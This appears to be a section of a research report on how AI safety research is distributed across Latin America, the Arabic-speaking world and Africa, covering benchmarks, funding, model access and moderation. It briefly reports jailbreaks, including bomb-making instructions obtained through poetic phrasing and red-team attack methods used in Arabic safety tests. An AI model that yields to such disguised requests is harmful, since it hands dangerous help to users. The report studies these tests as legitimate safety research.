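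Brazil has several small groups, including AI Safety Brazil. A research centre at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, which tests in English and Portuguese whether models refuse hateful requests. A Spain-based observatory of global catastrophic risks serves Spanish speakers. But no university in Latin America has a laboratory devoted to the technical safety of advanced models. Two of the region's best-known training programmes have closed: Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded, and a fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City.

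Some Latin American researchers work on these subjects in Britain and the United States. Their papers count towards those countries' totals, so a map of institutions understates Latin American expertise, though it accurately shows where a student could find a supervisor.

Brazil has come closest to having an institute. Its government announced one at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that would focus on environmental uses of AI. CEBRI, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, later proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute that would give technical advice rather than regulate, a role that suits a country that mostly uses other countries' models. The proposal has no budget or legal mandate.

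### Access to models and computing power

Institutes outside the United States depend on American companies, and increasingly on the American government, to let them test the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express.

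Even the British institute lost access to the latest models for a time. By September Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to a later version, Mythos 5.1. The press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

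In September, authorities in seven Latin American countries told reporters that they had trouble getting access to Mythos, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). Danielle Ayres, who directs information security at the Brazilian presidency's security office, had said in June that Brazil had studied other models and was well prepared for ordinary vulnerabilities, but could not prepare specifically for a model it had never examined (*Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais*, 2026).

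This barrier matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, and much less for other safety research. Anyone can question a public chatbot, and academics in Italy recently got bomb-making instructions from an AI model by phrasing their requests as poetry. Researchers can also download open-weight models, which the British institute found to be only a few months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Restricted access helps explain why so few countries test the newest models for hacking skills, but not why so many languages still lack a set of harmful prompts for testing models.

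Work on downloaded models does need computing power, which governments and foreign donors ration. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission* reports that the Indian government has approved 237 projects for subsidised use of 9.3 million GPU hours (one specialised chip running for one hour). That averages about 39,000 hours a project, enough to run four or five chips for a year, and the subsidy covers AI projects of every kind. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that the forum and Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, handed out 1.5 million GPU hours, enough to run about 170 chips for a year. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, also promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

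### Funders and salaries

American philanthropy pays for much of the field's independent research. One count of the acknowledgments in safety papers found Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation now called Coefficient Giving, credited in 120 papers. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, were credited in 10 and 8. Another source of money is the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the project's backers, including Anthropic, the American funder Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

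The American funder Open Philanthropy has been the main supporter of safety training in Latin America, giving roughly $800,000 in a handful of grants. That is little for a region of more than 600 million people, and relying on one source is risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, outreach across the region lost funding. National science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico pay for AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. Nearly all the safety programmes depend on American donors, and some local institutions hesitate to join because the institutions could look like branches of someone else's project.

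High pay at AI companies draws people away from public institutes, including Britain's, which is the richest. Apart from senior leaders, staff there can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down company offers worth millions of dollars. To compete with company pay, Bitkom, the German IT industry association, wants Germany's new institute to pay outside the normal public scales. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a cheaper approach, Australia's agreement with Britain to exchange staff and run joint research. Governments with less money or weaker ties to Britain have fewer such options.

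### Visas and migration

Researchers who cannot find a post at home may try to move abroad, or at least to meet potential collaborators at conferences, but visa refusals can prevent both. In 2018 Canadian officials refused visas to many African researchers invited to a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Montreal. The institutes' network held its 2026 meeting alongside another leading machine-learning conference, so researchers who cannot travel to these events miss government contacts as well as academic ones.

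The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year alone, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of this year's Stanford survey. By these figures, for every 100 who arrived in 2017, about 55 arrived in the year before the latest count and 11 in the latest, so about half of the whole fall happened in that one year.

Lynch does not say how much of the fall is due to visa rules, better jobs elsewhere or researchers' own preferences. The figures also cover all AI scholars, and safety researchers may have moved differently. The United States still has by far the most AI researchers and developers, and a drop in arrivals changes that total slowly. If the fall lasts, more researchers will build their careers elsewhere, but a graduate in Buenos Aires or Nairobi who stays at home will still find few permanent jobs in AI safety.

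## Arabic AI research and the weight of the Gulf states

Arab countries share a written language, but some have rich research systems and others have poor ones. The six Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) have about 60 million of the Arab world's roughly 490 million people, and three of them have paid for the best-known Arabic language models. Arabic AI is centred on the Gulf when measured by who funds these models, much less so by the number of papers, and hardly at all by the dialects that researchers study.

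### Who writes the papers

The broadest count, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (Arabov, 2026), covers 7,120 papers on processing Arabic by computer, about 82% of them published after 2020. Arabov found a country for only 2,568 papers (36.1%) and used affiliation counting for those. The last column below divides the Arab countries' counts by their approximate populations.

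| Country | Group | Papers | Papers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Gulf | 519 | 15 |
| United States | non-Arab | 463 | |
| Egypt | other Arab | 266 | 2 |
| Jordan | other Arab | 253 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | non-Arab | 212 | |
| United Arab Emirates | Gulf | 182 | 17 |
| Morocco | other Arab | 150 | 4 |
| France | non-Arab | 134 | |
| Algeria | other Arab | 134 | 3 |
| Qatar | Gulf | 123 | 40 |

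Institutions in the three Gulf states have 824 of these ten countries' 2,436 credits (34%), about as many as those in Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Algeria together (803, or 33%). Institutions in the three non-Arab countries have the other 809 (33%).

The Gulf states have about 12% of the Arab world's people but half of the Arab credits in the table. Their share of all Arab credits is probably somewhat lower, because only three of the twelve Arab countries outside the top ten are Gulf states. Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences between countries, since Jordan is not rich but produces more of these papers per head than Saudi Arabia or the Emirates.

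Saudi Arabia ranks first, but it leads Egypt by only 253 papers, and 4,552 papers have no known country. If Egypt's share of those were six percentage points larger than Saudi Arabia's, Egypt would lead. Arabov warns that records are more complete for wealthy institutions, especially Western and Gulf ones, so the table probably overstates the Gulf's share.

Some of the Gulf's papers also come from foreign universities with campuses there. Carnegie Mellon has 42 papers from its main campus and 32 from its branch in Qatar. Nizar Habash, who has the most papers in the collection (151), moved from Columbia University to New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, so his papers are counted as American before the move and Emirati after it.

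The study is a single-author preprint and contains errors. Arabov dates the Arabic language model AraBERT to 2018 while citing its 2020 paper, and describes universities in Tunisia and Jordan as being in non-Arab countries. The collection also includes work outside AI. Arabov kept papers whose title or abstract matched at least two terms from a list, which let in about 300 papers on medical questionnaires, and the ten most-cited items include a book on Arabic phonology. The rough three-way split is probably still right, but the exact ranks may not be.

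### Who builds and pays for the models

Five families of Arabic language models recur in the research, and institutions in the Gulf had a leading part in all of them.

| Model | Builders | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Jais | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and Inception, both in Abu Dhabi, with the American chip company Cerebras | Abu Dhabi's government and G42, the state-linked company behind Inception |
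| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi's government |
| ALLaM | Saudi Data and AI Authority, later the company Humain | Saudi government and its sovereign wealth fund |
| AceGPT | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, with partners in Shenzhen, China | Saudi and Chinese public institutions |
| Fanar | Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), Doha | Qatar's government and the state-backed Qatar Foundation |

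Even Nile-Chat and Atlas-Chat, built for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, came from a team led from MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on the successor to Jais, cites them as evidence that colloquial Arabic needs to be modelled directly, but notes that such efforts often adapt existing multilingual models and stay separate from the main Arabic ones.

Jais 2's developers trained the language model from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens (pieces of words) of Arabic, plus 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. They then taught it to follow instructions using examples in formal written Arabic and 17 dialects. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Few universities in Egypt or Morocco could pay for work on that scale.

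The Gulf states control the Arabic models, but these are not always the best models for Arabic. On a set of exam questions in Arabic dialects, the larger Jais 2 model scored 67.3%, while Qwen2.5-72B, an older general-purpose Chinese model, scored 71.6%. Jais 2 averaged about one percentage point higher than Qwen on four tests of Arabic culture. Arabic speakers also use American chatbots, and the Gulf's spending does not give its researchers a say in how American companies define harm.

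### Which dialects researchers study

Modern Standard Arabic is the formal variety that Arab countries share for news, schooling and official documents, while people generally speak dialects at home. Arabov searched titles and abstracts for the names of Arabic varieties and found Modern Standard Arabic in 1,553 papers, more than all the dialects combined. The table compares the dialect counts with the approximate population of the countries where people speak them. The Gulf row combines 105 mentions of Gulf Arabic in general with 35 of Najdi and one of Hejazi, both spoken in Saudi Arabia.

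| Dialect group | Papers | Population (millions) | Papers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 462 | 117 | 3.9 |
| Maghrebi | 341 | 105 | 3.2 |
| Levantine | 187 | 48 | 3.9 |
| Gulf, Najdi and Hejazi | 141 | 60 | 2.4 |
| Iraqi | 79 | 46 | 1.7 |
| Yemeni | 28 | 41 | 0.7 |
| Sudanese | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Hassaniya (mainly Mauritania) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Gulf dialects account for 11% of dialect mentions, so Gulf institutions have not produced a literature focused on their own dialects. Egyptian Arabic is mentioned more than three times as often, which Arabov attributes to Egypt's large media industry. Arabov also links the growth of work on Maghrebi Arabic to research groups in France and Morocco.

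Gulf speakers are not neglected, though. Roughly half the people in the Gulf are foreigners, many of whom don't speak Arabic. If one counts only citizens, the Gulf has about five papers per million people, more than Egypt. In one of the reviews Arabov cites, Ali and Barisci looked at 71 articles on detecting sentiment in Arabic text and found that Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Algeria were the dialect regions researchers studied most.

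Compared with these groups, speakers of Sudanese and Yemeni Arabic are understudied, with 48 papers for about 90 million people. Arabov found no work on automatically identifying either dialect, which a platform would need to do before it could send a post to a moderator who understands it. The Hassaniya figure is less certain because Arabov matched exact strings and would have missed any paper that spelled the name differently or wrote "Mauritanian Arabic". Spelling can't explain the Sudanese figure, because that name has few common variants.

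### Model results by country

Models may handle a dialect well even when few papers study it. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle dialects from 13 of the 22 Arab countries. A language model drafted short dialogues about daily life, such as food, weddings and mourning, and two native speakers from each country corrected the drafts and translated them into the local dialect. The model under test then had to choose the one culturally appropriate reply out of three, so guessing would score 33%.

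The table gives the results on dialogues about customs specific to one country. Hala-9B, from a Saudi university, was the strongest of the small Arabic-centred models, and Gemma-2-9B, from Google, was the strongest of the small multilingual models.

| Country | Hala-9B, standard Arabic (%) | Hala-9B, dialect (%) | Gemma-2-9B, dialect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine | 89.7 | 82.8 | 72.4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 84.7 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
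| Jordan | 88.2 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Egypt | 80.2 | 78.2 | 65.0 |
| Libya | 79.0 | 78.0 | 71.0 |
| Morocco | 85.4 | 73.8 | 48.5 |
| Syria | 72.3 | 70.2 | 57.4 |
| Lebanon | 75.8 | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 65.7 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Sudan | 74.3 | 66.0 | 52.8 |
| Yemen | 67.5 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| Algeria | 71.6 | 60.5 | 50.6 |
| Tunisia | 68.9 | 57.3 | 51.8 |

The United Arab Emirates, which paid for two of the five model families and hosts the university that made the test, is among the hardest countries for both models, while Saudi Arabia is among the easiest. When the dialogues are in dialect, the models score lowest on North Africa of any region, and Gemma's score on Moroccan customs falls from 72.8% in standard Arabic to 48.5% in Moroccan Arabic. Yemen is hard in both standard Arabic and dialect, which suggests that the models lack knowledge of the country as well as of its speech.

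Some of these scores come from very few dialogues. Jordan's 82.4% and 88.2% are 14 and 15 correct answers out of 17, so one more mistake would lower either score by about six points. The larger commercial models made far fewer errors. GPT-5 chose correctly in about 94% of all dialogues, whether in standard Arabic or dialect, compared with 78% in standard Arabic for the best small Arabic-centred model. That comparison favours GPT-5, because the researchers limited the Arabic-centred models to nine billion parameters or fewer.

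Producing a dialect is harder than understanding one. When the Saudi model ALLaM translated standard Arabic into each country's dialect, GPT-5 scored it from 1 to 5 on whether it had used the right variety. ALLaM received 4.2 for Egyptian, 3.3 for Saudi, 2.4 for Sudanese and Yemeni, and 2.1 for Moroccan. It presumably did better in Egyptian than in Saudi because the web holds more Egyptian text. These scores are only a rough guide, because GPT-5 also scored its own translations higher than those by native speakers.

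The dataset cost about $10,000, or less than $800 a country, not counting the researchers' own time. A university in Khartoum or Sana'a could in principle afford a test like this. War, closed campuses and the lack of a group to organise the work probably explain the missing dialects better than the price of annotation does.

This benchmark measures cultural knowledge, so a low score for a country doesn't show that a model is unsafe there. But a model that misreads a Yemeni conversation about a funeral is unlikely to correctly handle a Yemeni threat or a disguised request for a weapon.

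### What Arabic safety tests count as harm

Arabic has more safety tests than most languages outside English and Chinese, and Gulf laboratories made the two largest described here. These two tests differ in who wrote the questions and in what counts as harm.

*AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) came from QCRI in Doha. The researchers used Gulf money to hire data companies in Egypt and Syria, which recruited people to question Arabic chatbots through a website for three months. After the researchers removed careless contributors, 110 writers remained. Of these, 74 were Egyptian, 23 Syrian and 8 Sudanese, with one each from Algeria, Palestine, Tunisia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. All had at least a bachelor's degree.

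The writers submitted over 120,000 prompts. Two trained annotators sorted a random sample of 12,141 into a safe class and eight harmful ones, and labelled 1,258 as harmful:

- illegal activities, 476
- violence, 297
- invasion of privacy, 165
- terrorism or extremism, 83
- hate speech, 83
- explicit content, 29
- misinformation, 22
- other, such as insults, 103

These prompts are only partly naturalistic, although *SalamahBench* (2026), a later evaluation of Arabic models by dialect and harm category, describes them that way. The writers were asked to produce harmful prompts on a list of themes, from drug use to blackmail, so the mix reflects that list as well as what people want from a chatbot. The themes are close to those of English safety tests, but some prompts are local in content, such as a question about how to get rid of refugees "in our country".

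Software classified 84% of AraSafe's prompts as Modern Standard Arabic, and in a manual check of 500 the share was closer to 90%. The software labelled 582 prompts as Gulf Arabic and 305 as the Arabic of the Nile valley, yet 82 of the 110 writers were Egyptian or Sudanese and one came from a Gulf state. The software probably mislabelled many short texts, though the writers may have imitated other dialects. AraSafe is therefore a good test of formal Arabic, but its dialect results need caution.

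Mubarak and colleagues asked models to classify the prompts as safe or harmful rather than answer them. GPT-4o achieved a macro-F1 score (F1 averaged equally over the classes) of 89.0%. Among the smaller models, China's Qwen3-8B scored 81.7%, Fanar 78.9% and AceGPT 71.7%, while the other four, including Jais and ALLaM, scored between 35% and 49%. Fanar's makers and the test's makers belong to the same institute. A model can fail to label a prompt as harmful and still refuse to answer it, so these scores measure its usefulness as a filter better than its behaviour in conversation.

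The other large test covers politics. Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, built 5,799 questions, mostly at MBZUAI. They adapted 2,726 from a Chinese safety test and replaced local references, for example changing Tencent, a Chinese technology company, to Almarai, a Saudi food company. The other 3,073 concern sensitive matters in the Arab region. One native speaker drafted the original 1,024, and the team wrote two variants of each, one that disguises the risky request and one that is harmless but contains sensitive words. Of the 5,799 questions, 1,101 are about political topics, 541 about controversial history, and 384 about human rights and freedom of expression.

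Ashraf and colleagues scored every answer on contested topics twice, once from a government's viewpoint and once from its opponents'. One question was whether the Lebanese government tolerates corruption for personal gain. The Jais chatbot denied it and described the government's efforts against corruption, which counted as safe from the government's viewpoint and unsafe from the opposition's. When the question was reworded to ask for examples of corruption, Jais gave some, and the two ratings were reversed.

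All five models gave more unsafe answers by the government's standard than by the opposition's. On the regional questions, 54.9% of GPT-4o's answers were unsafe by the government's standard and 33.5% by the opposition's. For Jais, an Emirati model, the figures were 58.2% and 40.3%. Jais had the smallest gap of the five, as one would expect if it tilted slightly towards governments. But the gaps ranged only from 18 to 24 points, so this is weak evidence that Jais favoured official views.

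The scoring is uncertain. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample of Arabic answers, a human agreed with only 55% of its judgments that an answer was harmful. The sample covered five of the six risk areas. These were apparently the general ones, in which case nobody checked the political verdicts against a human reader's. Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, also found that automated judges perform poorly in Arabic compared with human annotators.

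Abed and colleagues wrote 801 prompts by hand, covering eight kinds of harm and eight ways of attacking a model, and had people rate the answers of seven leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ALLaM and Fanar. Most of the models failed to withstand half of the unsafe prompts, with large gaps on weapons and illegal drugs. One of the researchers, M Saiful Bari, was also the first author of the paper on ALLaM, so people who build Gulf models sometimes publish unflattering results about them. The ideal answers are in Modern Standard Arabic, which again leaves out the dialects.

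### Arabic content moderation

Arabic datasets for detecting abuse existed well before chatbots, and one review that Ashraf and colleagues cite covers 54 of them. The developers of Jais 2 combined 30 public collections into 205,125 examples and sorted them under headings that include race, religion, disability, social class and gender. A language model then wrote an explanation of each example and reported whether it agreed with the human label. The developers discarded the disagreements, and 136,393 examples remained after all the cleaning. This removes bad labels, but it probably also removes insults the model failed to recognize, which are likely to be in the dialects it handles worst. QCRI has also built *FanarGuard* (2025), a moderation filter for Arabic models that takes account of culture.

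These tools mainly look for abuse that a platform has missed, but Arabic speakers have also been harmed by platforms wrongly removing their posts. During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Facebook and Instagram removed many posts by Palestinians. Their owner, Meta, hired the consultancy BSR to investigate. BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had more often left up rule-breaking posts in Hebrew.

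BSR found no intentional bias and traced the difference to ordinary decisions about staff and software. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its systems searched Arabic posts more aggressively. It did not match Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect, so a Palestinian's post could reach someone who did not understand Palestinian Arabic. A contractor had also mistakenly put the hashtag for the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem on a block list.

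Meta has since built a Hebrew classifier and agreed to route Arabic posts by dialect where it could. But the Wall Street Journal reported that after the attacks of October 2023, Meta lowered how certain its software had to be before hiding a comment from the Palestinian territories, from 80% to 25%. Human Rights Watch then reviewed 1,050 takedowns and other restrictions, and concluded that 1,049 had affected peaceful support for Palestine. Because it had asked users to send in their cases, these figures don't show how often Meta's moderation was wrong. In 2024, after objections from its Oversight Board, Meta ended its blanket ban on using the Arabic word *shaheed* (roughly "martyr") for people on its list of dangerous individuals. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on severe violations, which should mean fewer wrongful removals and more abuse left online.

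The case of a Sudanese activist whose posts about a massacre keep disappearing shows why the dialect gap matters for safety. It also illustrates a harm that the Arabic tests mostly omit, which is treating harmless text as harmful. AraSafe measures whether a model recognises harmful requests, with safe prompts as the comparison. Only Ashraf and colleagues wrote a large set of harmless questions with sensitive words, 1,923 of them, to catch models that refuse too much.

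### State money and sensitive harms

Gulf laboratories are well placed to study many harms because they can pay hundreds of native speakers, train their own models and change those models when they find faults in testing. They have strong reasons to work on weapons, fraud, drugs, hate speech and false religious advice, on which their governments and users largely agree. Their position is more awkward for harms in which the state may itself be responsible.

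Political speech is the best-documented area. Ashraf and colleagues wrote questions on repression and human rights that give the opposition's viewpoint equal standing, which shows that a state-funded university can publish such work. The university, MBZUAI, advertised the study in *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025). The developers of Jais 2 then expanded the same list of harms to 30 types, 25 of them regional, and generated 116,000 questions and answers to train their model, about 66,000 of them on regional topics.

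The two viewpoints carried over in different forms. For questions on social inequality, the published instructions for Jais 2 call for answers that mention government programmes where relevant, explain the reasons for policies and point out the risk of resentment or disunity. Answers should also support marginalised people's views if data support them. The model must refuse if it can't follow the instructions safely and accurately. A user who asks why one region is poorer than another will probably get a careful answer that gives the government's side. This approach may be reasonable for a chatbot in a tense country, but it treats discontent as a risk to manage.

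The scheme also includes migrant workers, under "Labor Migration and Socioeconomic Justice", but this category covers only how a chatbot talks about them. None of the tests described here addresses software that screens workers, tracks them or cuts their pay. An Arabic test would also miss most of these workers. Many of the Gulf's workers speak Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali, Malayalam or Tagalog, and ask chatbots questions in those languages.

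The tests treat surveillance mainly as something that individuals do. AraSafe's example of an invasion of privacy is a request for help spying on one's boss. Ashraf and colleagues have 244 questions on leaks of personal information and 395 on leaks of information belonging to organisations and governments, so they treat the state more as an owner of secrets than as a possible spy. Laboratories abroad have done the best-known work on state surveillance. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with Israeli-made spyware sold to governments. The Emirati authorities jailed Mansoor the following year.

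None of this proves that funders steered researchers away from a topic. Chatbot safety tests in other languages rarely cover state surveillance either, because a list of prompts is a poor way to study it. No public record shows a Gulf government stopping an AI safety project, though a quietly dropped project would leave no record.

Political research carries personal risks, however. In 2018, Emirati authorities arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who worked on the country's security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying before the president pardoned him. In 2022, a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years over posts on Twitter. Later rulings shortened the term, and she left prison in 2025. Neither worked on AI, but a researcher in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, particularly a foreigner whose residence depends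 on an employer, could reasonably infer that some subjects are safer to avoid.

Researchers elsewhere in the region face similar dangers. In Cairo in 2016, kidnappers tortured and killed Giulio Regeni, a Cambridge doctoral student who was studying Egyptian trade unions, and Italian prosecutors have charged Egyptian security officers. Moving Arabic AI research from the Gulf to Egypt would expose researchers to different dialects, but it probably wouldn't let them study the police more freely.

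Funding, dialect and politics are hardest to separate in research on the wars in Sudan and Yemen. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates fought in Yemen from 2015. United Nations experts have described reports that the Emirates armed one side in Sudan as credible, but the Emirates deny doing so. A laboratory that depends on either government has a reason to avoid studying propaganda or calls to violence in those wars. Sudanese and Yemeni Arabic are also the least studied of the larger dialects, with 20 and 28 papers respectively.

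But poverty and war would produce the same gap even without pressure from funders. Fighting has closed universities in Khartoum, and few Yemeni institutions can support a research group. Papers on Iraqi Arabic are also scarce for the number of speakers, though the Gulf's governments have less to hide there. Some of the work on Sudan and Yemen comes from the Gulf, including the eight Sudanese writers in AraSafe and the dialogues from both countries in MBZUAI's benchmark. Jais 2's list of sensitive topics includes armed conflict and humanitarian law. A test of how models and moderation systems handle incitement in Sudanese Arabic would cost little compared with these projects. If a Gulf laboratory were willing to publish one that named all the parties to the war, that would be better evidence about its freedom than anything in the current record.

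## The view that the imbalance leaves most people's harms unstudied

Many researchers and officials in poorer countries see gaps like the one in Sudanese Arabic as part of a wider pattern. They argue that safety researchers study the harms they know, and that most of them know life in a few rich countries, so nobody measures the harms that AI does to most of the world's people. African writers have made this case in the most detail, and African governments make a version of it in diplomacy. Angola's president, João Lourenço, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "the voice of Africans must be heard" in the governance of AI, according to The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*. Kenya has asked that developing countries be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers".

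### From a researcher's experience to a company's policy

The argument doesn't depend on anyone being prejudiced. It describes a chain of ordinary decisions:

1. Researchers ask about harms they have met or read about.
2. They sort those harms into categories.
3. They write test prompts for each category, and the prompts become benchmarks.
4. Companies train models to do well on the benchmarks and build the thresholds in their safety policies around the same categories.
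5. Nobody measures a harm that has no category, so nobody has a figure to publish or a reason to fix it.

Fraud in Ghana shows how this might happen. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes criminals there who use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile-money scams. A safety team in California would probably have a category for fraud and test it with requests for phishing emails in English. A model could refuse all of those requests and still write a script in Twi, a Ghanaian language, for a caller who poses as a nephew in need of money. The model would still score as safe on fraud. A list of categories can therefore look complete even when its prompts leave out much of what happens to people.

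People who hold this view also object to who makes the decisions. Kofi Yeboah of the Mozilla Foundation, quoted in Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*, says that Africa's shortage of data centres gets the headlines but "a gap in who decides is harder to close". The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief from April 2026, argues that global rules are necessary but can't be enough without national bodies to oversee AI, because people experience AI's harms in local conditions.

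### Earlier versions of the argument

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, put the argument in historical terms, using "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker than in Britain. They propose that AI researchers question the assumptions in their technical work, that the powerful learn from people at the margins ("reverse tutelage"), and that communities renew their political ties with one another.

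In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) drew on 36 interviews and an analysis of how people in India talk about AI systems used there. They found that the usual methods for making AI fair rest on assumptions that often fail in India. Data can be unreliable for social and economic reasons, developers seem to apply double standards, and the public tends to admire AI without questioning it. Researchers also use Western categories to choose which groups to compare, so an American bias test, for example, will usually check race but not caste.

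Sambasivan and colleagues went further than the chain, warning that adapting a model to local conditions could be "window dressing" if its makers stay remote from the communities it harms. If that is right, a benchmark for caste bias would help less than the chain implies. All five researchers gave Google's California headquarters as their address, so counting papers by affiliation assigns this study of India to the United States.

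### The African agenda paper

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (August 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the view. Its 25 authors come from 14 institutions. Seven are from the Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank that led the work. Four are from Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, and three are from South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. At least five work for institutions based outside Africa: Oxford, Cambridge, the University of Luxembourg and Canada's International Development Research Centre, which also funds the Global Center.

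Segun and colleagues sort Africa's risks into the three groups used by the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned: malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. The main ones are:

- Elections. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election.
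- Surveillance. Ugandan police say that facial recognition helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will misuse cameras in the city of Bulawayo.
- Conflict. Deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech made ethnic tension worse during Ethiopia's Tigray war. Armed groups in Nigeria and Mali, which already raid military bases, might capture AI-enabled weapons.
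- Work. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by an industry association's count, and AI can do much of what call centres and outsourcing firms sell. MTN, a large African telecoms company, already answers customers with a chatbot.
- Dependence. American and Chinese companies supply most of the cloud services and models, and Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. So few African groups can run demanding tests on the most advanced models.

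Segun and colleagues also cover gender-based abuse, faulty medical and teaching tools, water use and electronic waste.

The evidence behind this list is uneven. The paper claims that altered audio clips and bots spread falsehoods in Kenya's 2022 election, but it cites a BBC article on misinformation about academic qualifications. Another example, the Nigerian government's demand for the power to delete tweets, doesn't involve AI. The paper doesn't rank the risks or estimate how many people each one affects. It is a good guide to what researchers could study in Africa, but it doesn't establish how large the harms are. A defender could fairly reply that this lack of measurement is exactly the paper's complaint, but that reply also makes the view hard to refute.

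#### The 26.8% figure

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data come from the first Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center also produces. A country qualified if researchers found evidence of a government framework, a government action or work by a body outside government. Only Kenya had all three.

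Because the threshold was low, 26.8% probably overstates the share of countries with real capacity. However, the data cover November 2021 to November 2023, before South Africa published its draft AI policy framework and the African Union adopted a continental strategy. The index also records what governments and organisations do about AI, not which harms researchers study, so it is better evidence of weak institutions than of unstudied harms.

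The second edition has newer data, from November 2023 to September 2025, but its indicators differ, so comparing the two can't show a trend. Africa averages 22 out of 100, against about 35 worldwide, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's summary of that edition, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Across the 39 African countries surveyed, there are 170 cases of a law or policy covering one of the index's topics, and 21% of these are legally enforceable. That averages about four topics per country, one of them with binding rules.

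### What became of the five proposals

Segun and colleagues proposed a human rights approach to AI safety, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum. About fifteen months later, progress on these proposals is very uneven.

Human rights protection has probably advanced least. Most African rules remain voluntary, and the second index documents unacceptably risky uses of AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. The African Union's Peace and Security Council held a ministerial meeting on AI in April 2026. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) welcomed the meeting's more sober tone but said the Council still needed a fuller human rights framework to address facial recognition and other tools of digital repression. Binding rules would restrain the governments that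 have to adopt them.

Africa still has no safety institute of the kind that Segun and colleagues proposed, which would test African models and secure enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign ones. In its *Communiqué* (2026), the African Union's Peace and Security Council told the Union's Commission only to "explore" a centre of excellence on AI, which would do research, coordinate policy and provide training.

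Two smaller bodies have started work. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in September 2025, with Canadian and British funding. According to the Global Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the hub is working with community organisations on a register of AI harms to women and girls, a direct attempt to build categories from the experience of the people affected. In October 2026 Eswatini's standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched a safety and standards centre, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. Its laboratory, which would test systems in light of African languages and social conditions, is still a proposal.

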